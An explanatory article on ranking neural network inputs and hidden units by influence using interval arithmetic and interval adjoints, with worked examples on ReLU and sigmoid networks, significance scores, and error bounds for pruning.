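# Ranking neural network inputs and hidden units by influence with guaranteed interval bounds

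## What it means to rank inputs and hidden units by influence

A neural network computes its output from its inputs through many small arithmetic steps. Most of these steps produce the values of hidden units, the internal quantities between the inputs and the output. Ranking inputs and hidden units by influence means ordering them by how much each can change the output. Engineers use such rankings to prune a network, by removing the units that matter least, and to explain its predictions. Interval adjoint significance analysis is one way to compute a ranking. It produces bounds that hold for every input in a stated region, including untested ones.

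The method comes from approximate computing, a field in which programmers give up some accuracy to save energy. In *Towards Automatic Significance Analysis for Approximate Computing*, Vassiliadis, Riehme and colleagues (2016) wanted to find the parts of a program that tolerate this loss of accuracy. Their intuition was that a variable is insignificant for an output if the output hardly changes as the variable moves within an interval. In *Interval Adjoint Significance Analysis for Neural Networks*, Afghan and Naumann (2020) applied this idea to trained networks, where the variables are the inputs and the hidden units. Below, "unit" refers to both.

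Ranking units by influence means asking how much each unit can change the output over a stated range of inputs. The range matters because a pixel may be irrelevant when its brightness runs from 0 to 0.1 but decide the result in the same network when it runs from 0 to 1. An input box states the range by giving a lower and an upper limit for every input. Afghan and Naumann use the smallest and largest values of each input in the training data as these limits.

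### Four notions of influence

Most work on influence concerns only inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a user who looks at a prediction and asks "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer is a list of attributions, one number per input. But "mattered" can mean at least four things, and each leads to a different computation.

The measure of influence that takes the least computation is the slope of the output at one point. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes the plain gradient method as taking the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to each input. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. The slope describes the effect of a very small change in an input, so where the output has levelled off, it is close to zero even if a larger change would alter the output a great deal.

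Measuring change against a baseline avoids that problem. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the inputs. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the actual input. Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines as all zeros, the mean of the data, a sample from the training set, or a specially made input such as a blurred copy of the image. Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any input that equals its baseline value, even if changing that input would strongly affect the output.

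One can also average over data. Afghan and Naumann discuss an earlier pruning method that computes the derivative of the output with respect to each unit at every training example and takes the mean. They object to the amount of computation this requires. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions Sobol attribution, which estimates importance from the variance of the output instead of from derivatives.

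The last notion, and the one that interval methods bound, is the largest effect that a unit can have anywhere in a region. It can reverse the ranking that the other notions give. An example is the function f = 10·max(0, x₁ − 0.9) + 0.5·x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the actual input is (0.5, 0.5), the baseline is (0, 0), and x₁ exceeds 0.9 in only one of a hundred training examples.

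| Notion of influence | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change against the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average slope over the data | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest change over the box | 1 | 0.5 |

The first three measures rank x₂ first, and two of them give x₁ no influence at all. The fourth ranks x₁ first. All four are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to delete an input and lose little accuracy on typical data has reason to prefer the average. Someone who must rule out a large error on any permitted input needs the largest change, but one rare corner of the box can dominate the resulting ranking. That corner may contain no real data, because a box built from separate limits on each input also includes combinations of values that never occur together.

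Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean an identical order). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that authors should report them along with the ranking. This also applies to interval methods, which need no baseline but require someone to choose the box.

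### Units, weights and activations

In a feedforward network the units form layers, and values flow from the inputs towards the output without loops. Each hidden unit multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed numbers, the weights, and adds them up together with another fixed number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies an activation function to z to get its value. Training sets the weights and biases, and ranking does not change them.

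Two activation functions matter here. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, with a kink at zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope peaks at 1/4 when z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Afghan and Naumann used sigmoid networks. Their network for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units each and 10 outputs, which makes 1,784 inputs and hidden units to rank.

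### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic bounds how far a unit's value can vary over an input box. It replaces every number in the computation with an interval and works with the limits, which requires four rules for a network. Trying many inputs and recording the extremes can miss the true extremes, because they may lie between the inputs tried.

- **Addition.** [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. For example, [1, 2] + [−3, 5] = [−2, 7].
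- **Multiplication by a constant.** k·[a, b] is [ka, kb] if k is positive or zero. If k is negative the limits change places: −2·[1, 3] = [−6, −2].
- **Multiplication of two intervals.** The limits are the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. For [−1, 2]·[3, 4] the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].
- **Monotone functions.** If g never decreases, g([a, b]) = [g(a), g(b)]. The sigmoid takes [−1, 2] to about [0.269, 0.881].

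Subtraction follows from the first two rules: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. The ReLU and the sigmoid are monotone, so the fourth rule covers them.

A hidden unit might compute z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, where both inputs lie in [0, 1]. The weighted terms lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 0], so with the bias, z lies in [−0.5, 2.5]. A ReLU maps this interval to [0, 2.5], and a sigmoid maps it to about [0.378, 0.924]. The width of the output interval, its upper limit minus its lower limit, is a first measure of how much the inputs can change the unit's output. It is 2.5 for the ReLU and about 0.55 for the sigmoid.

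These intervals are useful because of the enclosure property. If x lies in the interval X and y lies in Y, then the result of any operation on x and y lies in the interval that the rule produces from X and Y. Since this holds at each step, the final interval, called an enclosure, contains every value that the function takes on the box. Jeannerod and Revol, in *Floating Point Arithmetic and Rounding Error Analysis*, nickname this result "Thou shalt not lie". Rounding on a computer can break the property, so Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, explains that every lower limit must be rounded down and every upper limit rounded up. This slows the computation. Jeannerod and Revol put the overhead at around 20 times in practice, and at far more compared with highly optimised code.

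An enclosure contains every possible value, but it may also contain impossible ones. The standard example is x − x for x in [0, 1]. The true value is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (2018) points out is twice as wide as the domain. The rule uses only the limits of the two intervals, not the fact that both came from the same x, so the result also covers impossible cases such as 0 − 1. This is called the dependency problem, and the excess width of an enclosure over the true range is called overestimation.

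The excess can prevent a conclusion even for very short formulas. For 2x − x on the same interval, the rules give [−1, 2], so, as *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) shows, they fail to establish that the expression is never negative, even though it equals x. The bounds also depend on how the formula is written. *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* (van Emden and Moa, 2007) begins with the same point: "Expressions are not functions." Jeannerod and Revol evaluate three equivalent forms for x in [−2, 1]. The form x² − x + 1 gives [0, 7], x(x − 1) + 1 gives [−2, 7], and only (x − ½)² + ¾ gives the true range, [¾, 7].

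The last of the three forms gives the exact range because x occurs in it once. Ramon Moore proved in 1966 that interval evaluation in exact arithmetic gives the exact range whenever the function is continuous on the box and each variable occurs at most once in the expression. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) restates this theorem. Units in the first hidden layer meet the condition because each input enters the weighted sum once. Deeper units generally do not, because every input reaches them along several paths. For example, a network reproduces x − x if two ReLU units each copy the same input from [0, 1] and have output weights of 1 and −1. The output is always 0, but interval evaluation gives [−1, 1].

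Jeannerod and Revol note that computing the range of a function over a box is NP-hard in general, even approximately, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. An enclosure takes less computation and can be used instead.

### Derivatives for every unit at once

Vassiliadis and colleagues explain why a forward run in interval arithmetic, which yields an enclosure for each unit, is not enough to rank the units. The width of a unit's enclosure shows how much the unit varies with the inputs, but later operations may amplify or damp that variation before it reaches the output. For example, a hidden unit with a wide enclosure has no influence if its outgoing weight is zero. The output's enclosure cannot be used to rank the units either, because it combines the contributions of all of them. A ranking therefore also needs each unit's effect on the output, and the derivative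 is the natural candidate for measuring it.

Reverse-mode differentiation, also called the adjoint method or, in machine learning, backpropagation, computes these derivatives. Training uses the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, but a ranking, as Afghan and Naumann point out, uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the units.

Their example is f = sin(x₁·x₂). Let x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5. The forward pass computes the function one operation at a time and stores each result:

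v₁ = x₁·x₂ = 0.75
v₂ = sin(v₁) ≈ 0.682

The backward pass starts at the output and gives each quantity an adjoint, the derivative of the output with respect to that quantity. The output is v₂ itself, so its adjoint is 1. By the chain rule, each earlier adjoint is the later adjoint times the slope of the operation between them:

adjoint of v₁ = cos(v₁)·1 ≈ 0.732
adjoint of x₁ = x₂·0.732 ≈ 0.366
adjoint of x₂ = x₁·0.732 ≈ 1.098

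Near this point, the output is about three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The backward pass needs the stored values because cos(v₁) requires v₁, and the last two lines require x₂ and x₁. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) says that any implementation must not overwrite intermediate values before the backward pass has used them.

When a quantity feeds several later ones, its adjoint is the sum of the contributions propagated back from each of them. This applies to nearly every unit in a network, since a hidden unit usually feeds every unit in the next layer. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) work through an example of such a sum in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*.

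In the example, the backward pass computed the derivative with respect to v₁ on the way to the inputs. A hidden unit plays the same role in a network as v₁ does in the example, so one backward pass from an output gives the derivatives with respect to every hidden unit as well as every input. The alternatives scale badly. Changing each unit slightly in turn and measuring the effect on the output takes a new evaluation per unit, and forward-mode differentiation, which propagates derivatives from the inputs onwards, takes one pass per input, or 784 for the MNIST network.

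According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a gradient in reverse mode takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, always below 6 and typically 2 to 3. In their test on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, reverse mode took about twice as long as evaluating the function alone, forward mode almost 8 times as long, and numerical differences almost 29 times as long. The drawback of reverse mode is its memory use, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations.

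All of these derivatives are computed at a single point. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the same backward pass gives x₁ an adjoint of exactly 0, because x₂ is a factor in that adjoint. With x₁ unchanged and x₂ = 0.5, the adjoint of x₁ is about 0.44. If the input box allows both values of x₂, neither adjoint alone bounds the influence of x₁.

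## Bounding derivatives with one backward pass

The backward pass can cover a whole input box by running on intervals instead of numbers. The forward pass first computes an enclosure for every unit. The backward pass then applies the chain rule, using for each operation an interval that contains every slope the operation can have over the box. This gives each unit an interval adjoint, which is an enclosure of the derivative of the output with respect to that unit.

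This works for the same reason that interval evaluation does. At any single point in the box, an ordinary backward pass uses values and slopes that lie inside the corresponding intervals, so by the enclosure property its adjoints lie inside the interval adjoints. According to Riehme and Naumann in *Significance Analysis for Numerical Models*, the limits of an interval adjoint are the function's smallest and largest slopes in the interval if there is no overestimation; with overestimation, the lower limit may be too low and the upper limit too high, but no slope falls outside them.

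### The sine example over a box

The earlier example from Afghan and Naumann, f = sin(x₁·x₂), shows what changes when the inputs are intervals. Let x₁ lie in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]. The forward pass gives

v₁ = [0.5, 1.5]·[−0.5, 0.5] = [−0.75, 0.75]
v₂ = sin([−0.75, 0.75]) ≈ [−0.682, 0.682]

and the backward pass, starting from [1, 1] at the output, gives

adjoint of v₁ = cos([−0.75, 0.75])·[1, 1] ≈ [0.732, 1]
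adjoint of x₁ = [−0.5, 0.5]·[0.732, 1] = [−0.5, 0.5]
adjoint of x₂ = [0.5, 1.5]·[0.732, 1] ≈ [0.366, 1.5]

The cosine equals 0.732 at both limits and rises to 1 in between, so evaluating it only at the limits would miss the largest slope.

The interval adjoint of x₂ is entirely positive, which proves that f increases with x₂ everywhere in the box. The interval adjoint of x₁ contains zero, so it does not establish whether f increases or decreases with x₁.

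Both intervals are slightly too wide. The true ranges of the two derivatives are about [−0.484, 0.484] and [0.484, 1.5]. The excess width comes from the dependency problem, which affects the backward pass as well as the forward pass. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁·cos(x₁·x₂), where x₁ occurs twice. The computed lower limit of 0.366 uses x₁ = 0.5 for the first occurrence and x₁ = 1.5 for the second.

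### Origins in global optimisation

Researchers in global optimisation used interval derivatives of this kind well before anyone applied them to neural networks. Their algorithms divide a search region into boxes and discard those that cannot contain the minimum, so they need bounds that hold over entire boxes. In *Interval Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs for Global Optimization*, Schichl and Neumaier (2003) represent a function as a graph with one node per operation and propagate interval derivatives backwards through it. They remark that this hardly differs from computing an ordinary gradient, since the chain rule has the same form.

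One of their examples is f = (4x₁ − x₂x₃)(x₁x₂ + x₃), with x₁ in [1, 2] and the other two variables in [3, 4]. At the point (2, 4, 4) the gradient is (16, −64, −56). Over the whole box, the backward pass bounds the three partial derivatives by [−24, 45], [−72, −19] and [−60, −19]. The last two intervals are entirely negative, so f is smallest where x₂ and x₃ are largest, and a search for the minimum can fix both at 4. The first interval includes both positive and negative values. The derivative with respect to x₁ does change sign on the box, but its true range is narrower, [−16, 33].

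### The same pass, layer by layer

A feedforward network has a regular structure, so the computation can proceed one layer at a time, whereas a general program needs a graph with a node for every operation. The weights of a layer form a matrix W with one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each unit in the previous layer, and the biases form a vector b.

On the forward pass it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre and its radius (half its width). If the previous layer has centres c and radii r, the weighted sums of the next layer have

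centre = Wc + b
radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The sign of a weight affects the centre, but a negative weight spreads the result as much as a positive one of the same size. For the hidden unit z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 with inputs in [0, 1], which the previous section evaluated, the centre is 2·0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the radius is 2·0.5 + 1·0.5 = 1.5. This gives [−0.5, 2.5], the same interval as before.

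The activation function is then applied to the lower and upper limits of each weighted sum. These two values are enough to bound the output of a ReLU or sigmoid unit because both functions are monotone. *Towards Sobolev Pruning* (Kichler, Afghan and Naumann, 2023) uses the SiLU, z times the sigmoid of z, in a network that prices financial options. The SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28 before it rises, so the enclosure must include this minimum whenever the interval of the weighted sum contains the point where it occurs.

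The backward pass starts with [1, 1] at the chosen output and [0, 0] at all the others. At each layer it takes two steps:

1. Multiply the interval adjoint of each unit by the interval of slopes that its activation function can have over the box. This gives the interval adjoint of the weighted sum z.
2. Pass the result through the transposed weight matrix to reach the previous layer. Split W into W₊, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W₋, which keeps the negative ones. If the adjoints of the weighted sums have lower limits l and upper limits u, the previous layer has

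lower limits = W₊ᵀl + W₋ᵀu
upper limits = W₊ᵀu + W₋ᵀl

The split is necessary because multiplying by a negative number swaps the endpoints of an interval. Suppose a unit feeds two others with weights 2 and −1, and the adjoints of their weighted sums are [1, 3] and [0, 4]. The first contributes [2, 6] and the second [−4, 0], so the unit's interval adjoint is their sum, [−2, 6].

Afghan and Naumann represent each fixed weight as an interval with equal lower and upper bounds so that the same interval code can process both weights and units.

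### Slopes of the ReLU

The only new ingredient in step 1 is the interval of slopes. For a ReLU, it depends on the limits of the weighted sum z that the forward pass has already computed:

| Weighted sum over the box | State of the ReLU | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit above 0 | Always on | [1, 1] |
| Upper limit below 0 | Always off | [0, 0] |
| Interval contains 0 | Undecided | [0, 1] |

An always-on unit passes its adjoint interval back unchanged, and an always-off unit sets it to zero. An undecided unit extends the interval to include zero, so [2, 3] becomes [0, 3].

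The function y = 2·ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 3] shows the effect of a single undecided unit. The weighted sum x − 1 lies in [−1, 2], so the ReLU's slope lies in [0, 1], and multiplying by the output weight of 2 gives x an interval adjoint of [0, 2]. The function's slope is 0 for x below 1 and 2 for x above 1, but the interval also includes every value in between. These intermediate values are average slopes over parts of the box. From x = 0 to x = 3, for example, y rises from 0 to 4, an average slope of 4/3. On the smaller box [1.5, 3], the unit is always on, so the interval adjoint shrinks to [2, 2].

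The ReLU has no ordinary derivative at its kink. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, point out that existing differentiation software returns an arbitrary number from [0, 1] there. This can produce a wrong derivative. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that takes the ReLU's slope at the kink to be 0 computes a derivative of 0 at x = 0.

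Laurel and colleagues use Frank Clarke's generalised derivative. At a kink, it consists of the limits of the ordinary derivative as the kink is approached through points where that derivative exists, together with every value between those limits. For the ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 from the left and 1 from the right, so it is [0, 1]. They prove that interval rules of this kind enclose the generalised derivative at every point of the box. In the example, each of the two terms contributes [0, 1], and their sum, [0, 2], is too wide but contains the correct slope of 1.

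The proof requires the function to be continuous. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 has slope 0 on both sides of the jump, so joining the two slopes would give the interval [0, 0] even though the output changes by 1. The guarantee therefore does not cover networks that use step activations or round their intermediate values. Riehme and Naumann had already listed rounding to whole numbers among the operations their analysis could not yet handle.

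A program can also implement the ReLU as a comparison that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Deussen, Riehme and Naumann note in *Interval-Adjoint Significance Analysis* that the comparison has no defined result when the interval for z contains the threshold. Their tool for general programs then splits the analysis into two cases. In a network with 20 undecided units, this could produce up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. The slope interval [0, 1] covers both cases in one pass but gives a looser bound.

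### Slopes of the sigmoid

The sigmoid's slope changes continuously, peaking at 1/4 when z = 0 and falling on both sides. Over an interval, the slope is therefore smallest at the limit farther from zero. The largest slope is 1/4 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise occurs at the limit nearer to zero. For z in [−1, 2], the slope is about 0.197 at −1 and 0.105 at 2, so its range is [0.105, 0.25].

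An implementation that ignores this shape can give much looser bounds. Code often computes the slope of the sigmoid s as s(1 − s) because s is already available. On [−1, 2], s lies in about [0.269, 0.881] and 1 − s in [0.119, 0.731]. Multiplying these intervals gives [0.032, 0.644], whose upper limit is more than twice the sigmoid's maximum slope. This is the dependency problem again, because s appears twice in the formula, and every sigmoid layer would add to the excess.

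### A two-layer network worked through

Kichler and colleagues print a complete trace for a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output. Both inputs lie in [1, 10]. With the units numbered h₁ to h₄, the intervals in the trace imply these weights and biases, after rounding:

h₁ = ReLU(0.1254x₁ + 0.0277x₂ + 0.162)
h₂ = ReLU(0.1121x₁ − 0.0023x₂ + 0.279)
h₃ = ReLU(0.157h₁ + 0.267h₂ + 0.094)
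h₄ = ReLU(0.494h₁ + 0.848h₂ + 0.299)
y = 0.4287h₃ + 1.3663h₄ + 0.218

The forward pass adds up the weighted intervals and the bias for each unit:

| Unit | First term | Second term | Bias | Enclosure of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | [0.125, 1.254] | [0.028, 0.277] | 0.162 | [0.315, 1.693] |
| h₂ | [0.112, 1.121] | [−0.023, −0.002] | 0.279 | [0.368, 1.397] |
| h₃ | [0.050, 0.267] | [0.098, 0.373] | 0.094 | [0.241, 0.733] |
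| h₄ | [0.156, 0.836] | [0.312, 1.185] | 0.299 | [0.766, 2.321] |
| y | [0.103, 0.314] | [1.047, 3.171] | 0.218 | [1.369, 3.703] |

All four lower limits of the hidden units are positive, so every ReLU is always on and leaves its interval unchanged. On the backward pass every slope is [1, 1], and only the weights matter:

| Unit | Calculation | Interval adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| y | start | 1 |
| h₄ | 1.3663·1 | 1.3663 |
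| h₃ | 0.4287·1 | 0.4287 |
| h₂ | 0.267·0.4287 + 0.848·1.3663 | 1.2733 |
| h₁ | 0.157·0.4287 + 0.494·1.3663 | 0.7421 |
| x₁ | 0.1254·0.7421 + 0.1121·1.2733 | 0.236 |
| x₂ | 0.0277·0.7421 − 0.0023·1.2733 | 0.018 |

The printed trace ends at the first hidden layer, and the last two rows extend it by one step. Each interval adjoint is a single number because every ReLU is on throughout this box, so the network is linear there and computes y ≈ 0.236x₁ + 0.018x₂ + 1.141.

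Even so, the output enclosure from the forward pass is slightly wider than the range of the linear formula, which is about 1.395 to 3.676. The input x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂, but the forward pass takes the worst case for each unit separately, as if x₂ could be 1 for one and 10 for the other. The backward pass avoids this error by adding the two effects with their signs.

The derivative bounds also apply only to the network, not to the function it is meant to approximate. Kichler and colleagues present the network as an approximation of ln(x₁x₂) + cos(x₁/x₂), which is far from linear. At (1, 10) that function is about 3.30, while the network with the weights above outputs about 1.55.

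The example has no undecided units, which are the method's main difficulty. If the box is widened to [−5, 10] for both inputs, the weighted sums of h₁ and h₂ can be negative, so both units become undecided, while h₃ and h₄ stay on because their weights and biases are all positive. The interval adjoint of x₁ becomes [0, 0.236] and that of x₂ becomes [−0.003, 0.021]. The sign of x₂'s effect is no longer certain, and its largest possible slope has grown. The intervals are still exact in this small case. For instance, the slope with respect to x₂ is 0.021 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

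### How much computation the passes take

Each pass uses each weight in two multiplications, one for each limit (or one for the centre and one for the radius). The MNIST network has 647,000 weights, so the forward pass takes about 1.3 million multiplications, twice as many as an ordinary evaluation. A backward pass from one output also takes about 1.3 million.

The slopes from the forward pass can be reused for every output, but each output needs its own backward pass, so the ten digits require ten backward passes. Starting all ten outputs at [1, 1] in a single pass would instead bound the derivative of their sum. The network of Afghan and Naumann ends in a softmax, which turns the ten results into probabilities that always add up to 1. The true derivative of their sum is therefore zero, so a bound on it would be useless here.

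The whole interval analysis takes about twice the arithmetic of computing the same ten gradients at one training example. The averaging method that Afghan and Naumann wanted to replace repeats the gradient computation at every example, and CIFAR-10, another of their image datasets, has 50,000 examples. The layer-by-layer form also needs little memory because passing adjoints through fixed weights requires no stored values. The backward pass needs only one slope interval per hidden unit, or 2,000 numbers for the MNIST network.

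A forward pass can also compute derivative bounds together with the values. Laurel and colleagues give each quantity a second interval that encloses its derivative with respect to one chosen input. Like all forward-mode differentiation, this takes one pass per input. That suits their problem, because the only input that varies is the amount of haze, contrast change or rotation applied to an image. On a network with more than 62,000 neurons, their tool DeepJ processed 100 images in a median time of under 15 seconds for haze or contrast.

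The two directions can also give different bounds. Suppose an undecided unit feeds two always-on units whose effects on the output cancel. The backward pass adds the effects first to get 0, then multiplies by [0, 1], which still gives 0. The forward pass multiplies first and gets [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. If the cancellation happens before the undecided unit, the forward pass gives the tighter bound.

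### Rounding

All of these bounds assume exact arithmetic. A strict guarantee requires outward rounding (lower limits down, upper limits up) in both the forward and backward passes. Deussen and colleagues do this by combining dco/c++, an automatic differentiation library, with the interval library filib++. Ordinary deep-learning code rounds to the nearest floating-point number, so using it to implement the layer-by-layer algorithm gives very good approximations of the bounds, without a strict guarantee.

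Safe rounding may change the bounds very little in practice. Laurel and colleagues ran DeepJ with and without it and compared the resulting bounds on how fast the network's output can change. The relative differences were below 10⁻¹⁰ in every case, and safe rounding took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long. This slowdown is far below the factor of 20 that Jeannerod and Revol report for interval arithmetic in general, partly because the baseline was already an interval computation.

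Differences that small are possible only with 64-bit numbers. Deep-learning code commonly uses 32 bits or fewer, where each operation can introduce a relative error of about 10⁻⁷ or more. This rarely affects a ranking unless two units are nearly tied. It matters more when a ReLU's weighted sum has a limit very close to zero. Rounding can then make an undecided unit appear to be always off, and the backward pass would drop its effect entirely.

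## The significance score and what it bounds

The two interval passes give each unit an enclosure and an interval adjoint. To rank the units, the method combines these into one number per unit, the significance score, which is the width of the enclosure multiplied by the largest absolute value in the interval adjoint. Earlier versions of the method used other formulas, some of which order the units very differently.

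### Origins in energy saving

The score dates from SCoRPiO, a European research project on approximate computing. According to Riehme and Naumann, the project set out to solve the problem that computers treat every step of a program as equally important, although a subset of the steps may be enough for an acceptable result. In the slides for their case study, Deussen and colleagues list three ways to save energy on the remaining steps: running them on low-power but unreliable hardware, computing them with lower precision, or replacing them with constants or simpler expressions.

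Vassiliadis and colleagues tried this on five programs, including an edge-detection filter, an image compressor and a simulation of argon atoms. The analysis ranked the parts of each program, and the programmers used the ranking to divide the work into tasks and write versions of the less significant ones that needed less computation. A single setting then fixed the share of tasks that had to run exactly, starting with the most significant. Energy use fell by 31% to 91% compared with exact execution, with a mean of 56%.

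In the atom simulation, when no task had to run exactly, the program used 820 joules and had a relative error of 0.006%. Loop perforation, which skips a share of the loop iterations regardless of their significance, used 5,475 joules and had a larger error of 0.02%. These experiments used the scores only as a ranking, and the researchers measured the loss of quality afterwards rather than predicting it from the scores.

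### Competing formulas

Let [v] be the enclosure of a unit, [d] its interval adjoint and [y] the enclosure of the output. In 2015 Riehme and Naumann listed three possible criteria, in a paper that they described as work in progress:

- the width of the product [v]·[d]
- the width of [d] alone
- the largest absolute value in [d], times the width of [y], divided by the width of [v]

They used the first in all their examples, and Vassiliadis and colleagues kept it. Deussen and colleagues switched in 2016 to the formula that gives the significance score its present form:

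S = (width of [v]) · (largest absolute value in [d])

Afghan and Naumann took S over for neural networks, and Kichler and colleagues use it unchanged.

Two small functions show how much the formulas can differ. The first is y = ½(v − 99)² with v in [100, 101], where the slope v − 99 lies in [1, 2]. The second, from Riehme and Naumann, is y = log(x₁) + x₂ with x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [1, 20]. The last row of the table gives the true maximum change in y that each variable can cause.

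| Criterion | v | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of [v]·[d] | 102 | 1.5 | 19 |
| Width of [d] | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Largest slope · width of [y] / width of [v] | 3 | 19.7 | 1.04 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| True largest effect | 1.5 | 0.693 | 19 |

The second and third criteria both rank x₁ above x₂, although x₂ can change the output 27 times as much. The width of [d] measures how much the slope varies, so it is zero for any variable that enters linearly, however steep the line. The third criterion divides by the width of [v], so x₂'s wide range lowers its score. Both criteria also depend on the choice of units. Converting a length from metres to millimetres divides the slope by 1,000 and multiplies the width of [v] by 1,000. This divides the second criterion by 1,000 and the third by a million, but leaves S and the width of the product unchanged.

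A different defect of the product formula is that its result depends on where zero lies on the scale. Suppose a temperature ranges from 280 to 300 kelvin and the output's slope with respect to it lies in [0.5, 1]. The product is [140, 300], with a width of 160. In degrees Celsius, the same temperature ranges from 6.85 to 26.85, and the width of the product drops to about 23.4. S is 20 on both scales. Two units with identical effects can therefore get very different product scores just because one has a larger average value.

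The product formula never gives less than S, because the interval [v]·[d] contains every value of v multiplied by the steepest slope in [d], and those products alone span a width of S. Any quantity that S bounds from above is therefore also bounded by the product formula, but S is at least as tight. The two are equal whenever the slope is a single number, as in a network whose ReLUs are always on.

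Even S can exceed the true effect. In the logarithm example, it multiplies the full width of x₁ by a slope of 1, but the slope is 1 only at x₁ = 1 and falls to 0.5 by x₁ = 2. Riehme and Naumann used the product formula with a significance threshold of 1 in this example. They found log(x₁) insignificant, with a score of 0.693, but x₁ significant, with a score of 1.5, even though x₁ affects the output only through its logarithm.

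### From a score to an error bound

Deussen and colleagues call a variable insignificant if S is at most a threshold ε, and they replace it with the midpoint of its enclosure. Afghan and Naumann do the same with the units they prune. Neither paper derives a bound on the resulting error, but one follows from the mean value theorem.

Take any input from the box, and let g(t) be the network's output when unit v has the value t. The other units in v's layer keep the values that they have for this input, and the later layers recompute theirs. If t is v's normal value, g(t) is the normal output. The bound rests on three facts:

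1. The normal value of v lies in its enclosure. The forward pass guarantees this for every input in the box.
2. The slope of g lies in the interval adjoint of v for every t in the enclosure.
3. The change in g between two values of t equals the distance between them times a slope that lies in the interval adjoint. For a smooth activation function this is the mean value theorem. For ReLUs, g consists of straight pieces, and the overall slope is an average of the slopes of those pieces.

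Two values in the enclosure differ by at most its width, and the slope is at most the largest absolute value in the interval adjoint. Moving one unit anywhere within its enclosure therefore changes the output by at most S. Every value in the enclosure is within half the width of the midpoint, so replacing the unit with its midpoint changes the output by at most S/2. Both bounds hold for every input in the box.

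The second fact requires more than a bound on the network's derivatives in normal operation, because changing v alone can produce a combination of values that no input produces. For example, let x lie in [1, 2], let the hidden units a and b both copy x, and let y = ReLU(a − b − 0.1). In normal operation a equals b, so the ReLU's input is always −0.1 and the slope of y with respect to a is 0. A score built from those slopes would be 0. But replacing a with the constant 1.5 changes the output at x = 1 from 0 to 0.4.

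The interval passes avoid this mistake because they treat a and b as independent. They put the ReLU's input in [−1.1, 0.9], so the ReLU is undecided, and a gets a slope interval of [0, 1] and a score of 1. The bound of 0.5 covers the actual error of 0.4. The independence assumption causes overestimation, but it also makes the removal bound valid. Vassiliadis and colleagues state the property that the argument needs, which is that the interval adjoint contains the derivative for every combination of an input in the box and a value in the unit's enclosure.

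### Checking the bound on the 2015 examples

Riehme and Naumann used a weaker test for their replacements, checking only that the output's new range lay inside the original one. In the logarithm example, they replaced log(x₁) with its midpoint, about 0.347, and the output's range shrank from [1, 20.7] to [1.35, 20.3]. Any constant from the unit's enclosure passes this test, because fixing a value can only shrink the output's enclosure. Replacing x₂ with 10.5 would also pass, even though it would cause errors of up to 9.5. The score of log(x₁) is more informative because it bounds the error by 0.347, which is exactly the error at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2.

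Another of their examples shows how badly the weaker test can mislead. The program computes v₄ = √(1/x³) and then y = v₄·x, which simplifies to 1/√x. For x between 10,000 and 36,000, the true output lies between about 0.0053 and 0.01. The product formula gives v₄ a score of about 0.035, below the chosen threshold of 0.04, so they replaced v₄ with a constant of about 7.15·10⁻⁷. The new output range, [0.00715, 0.0257], again lies inside the original enclosure, which overestimation had widened to [0.00146, 0.036]. Yet at x = 36,000 the simplified program returns 0.0257 instead of 0.0053, and its output increases with x when it should decrease.

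The score S of v₄ is about 0.031, three times the largest true output, so the replacement may be useless. A threshold for S only makes sense relative to the size of the output. The constant that replaced v₄ was also slightly off the midpoint of v₄, because the midpoint was taken one step earlier, before the square root. The exact midpoint would have limited the error to S/2, about 0.015, and the error at x = 36,000 reaches that limit.

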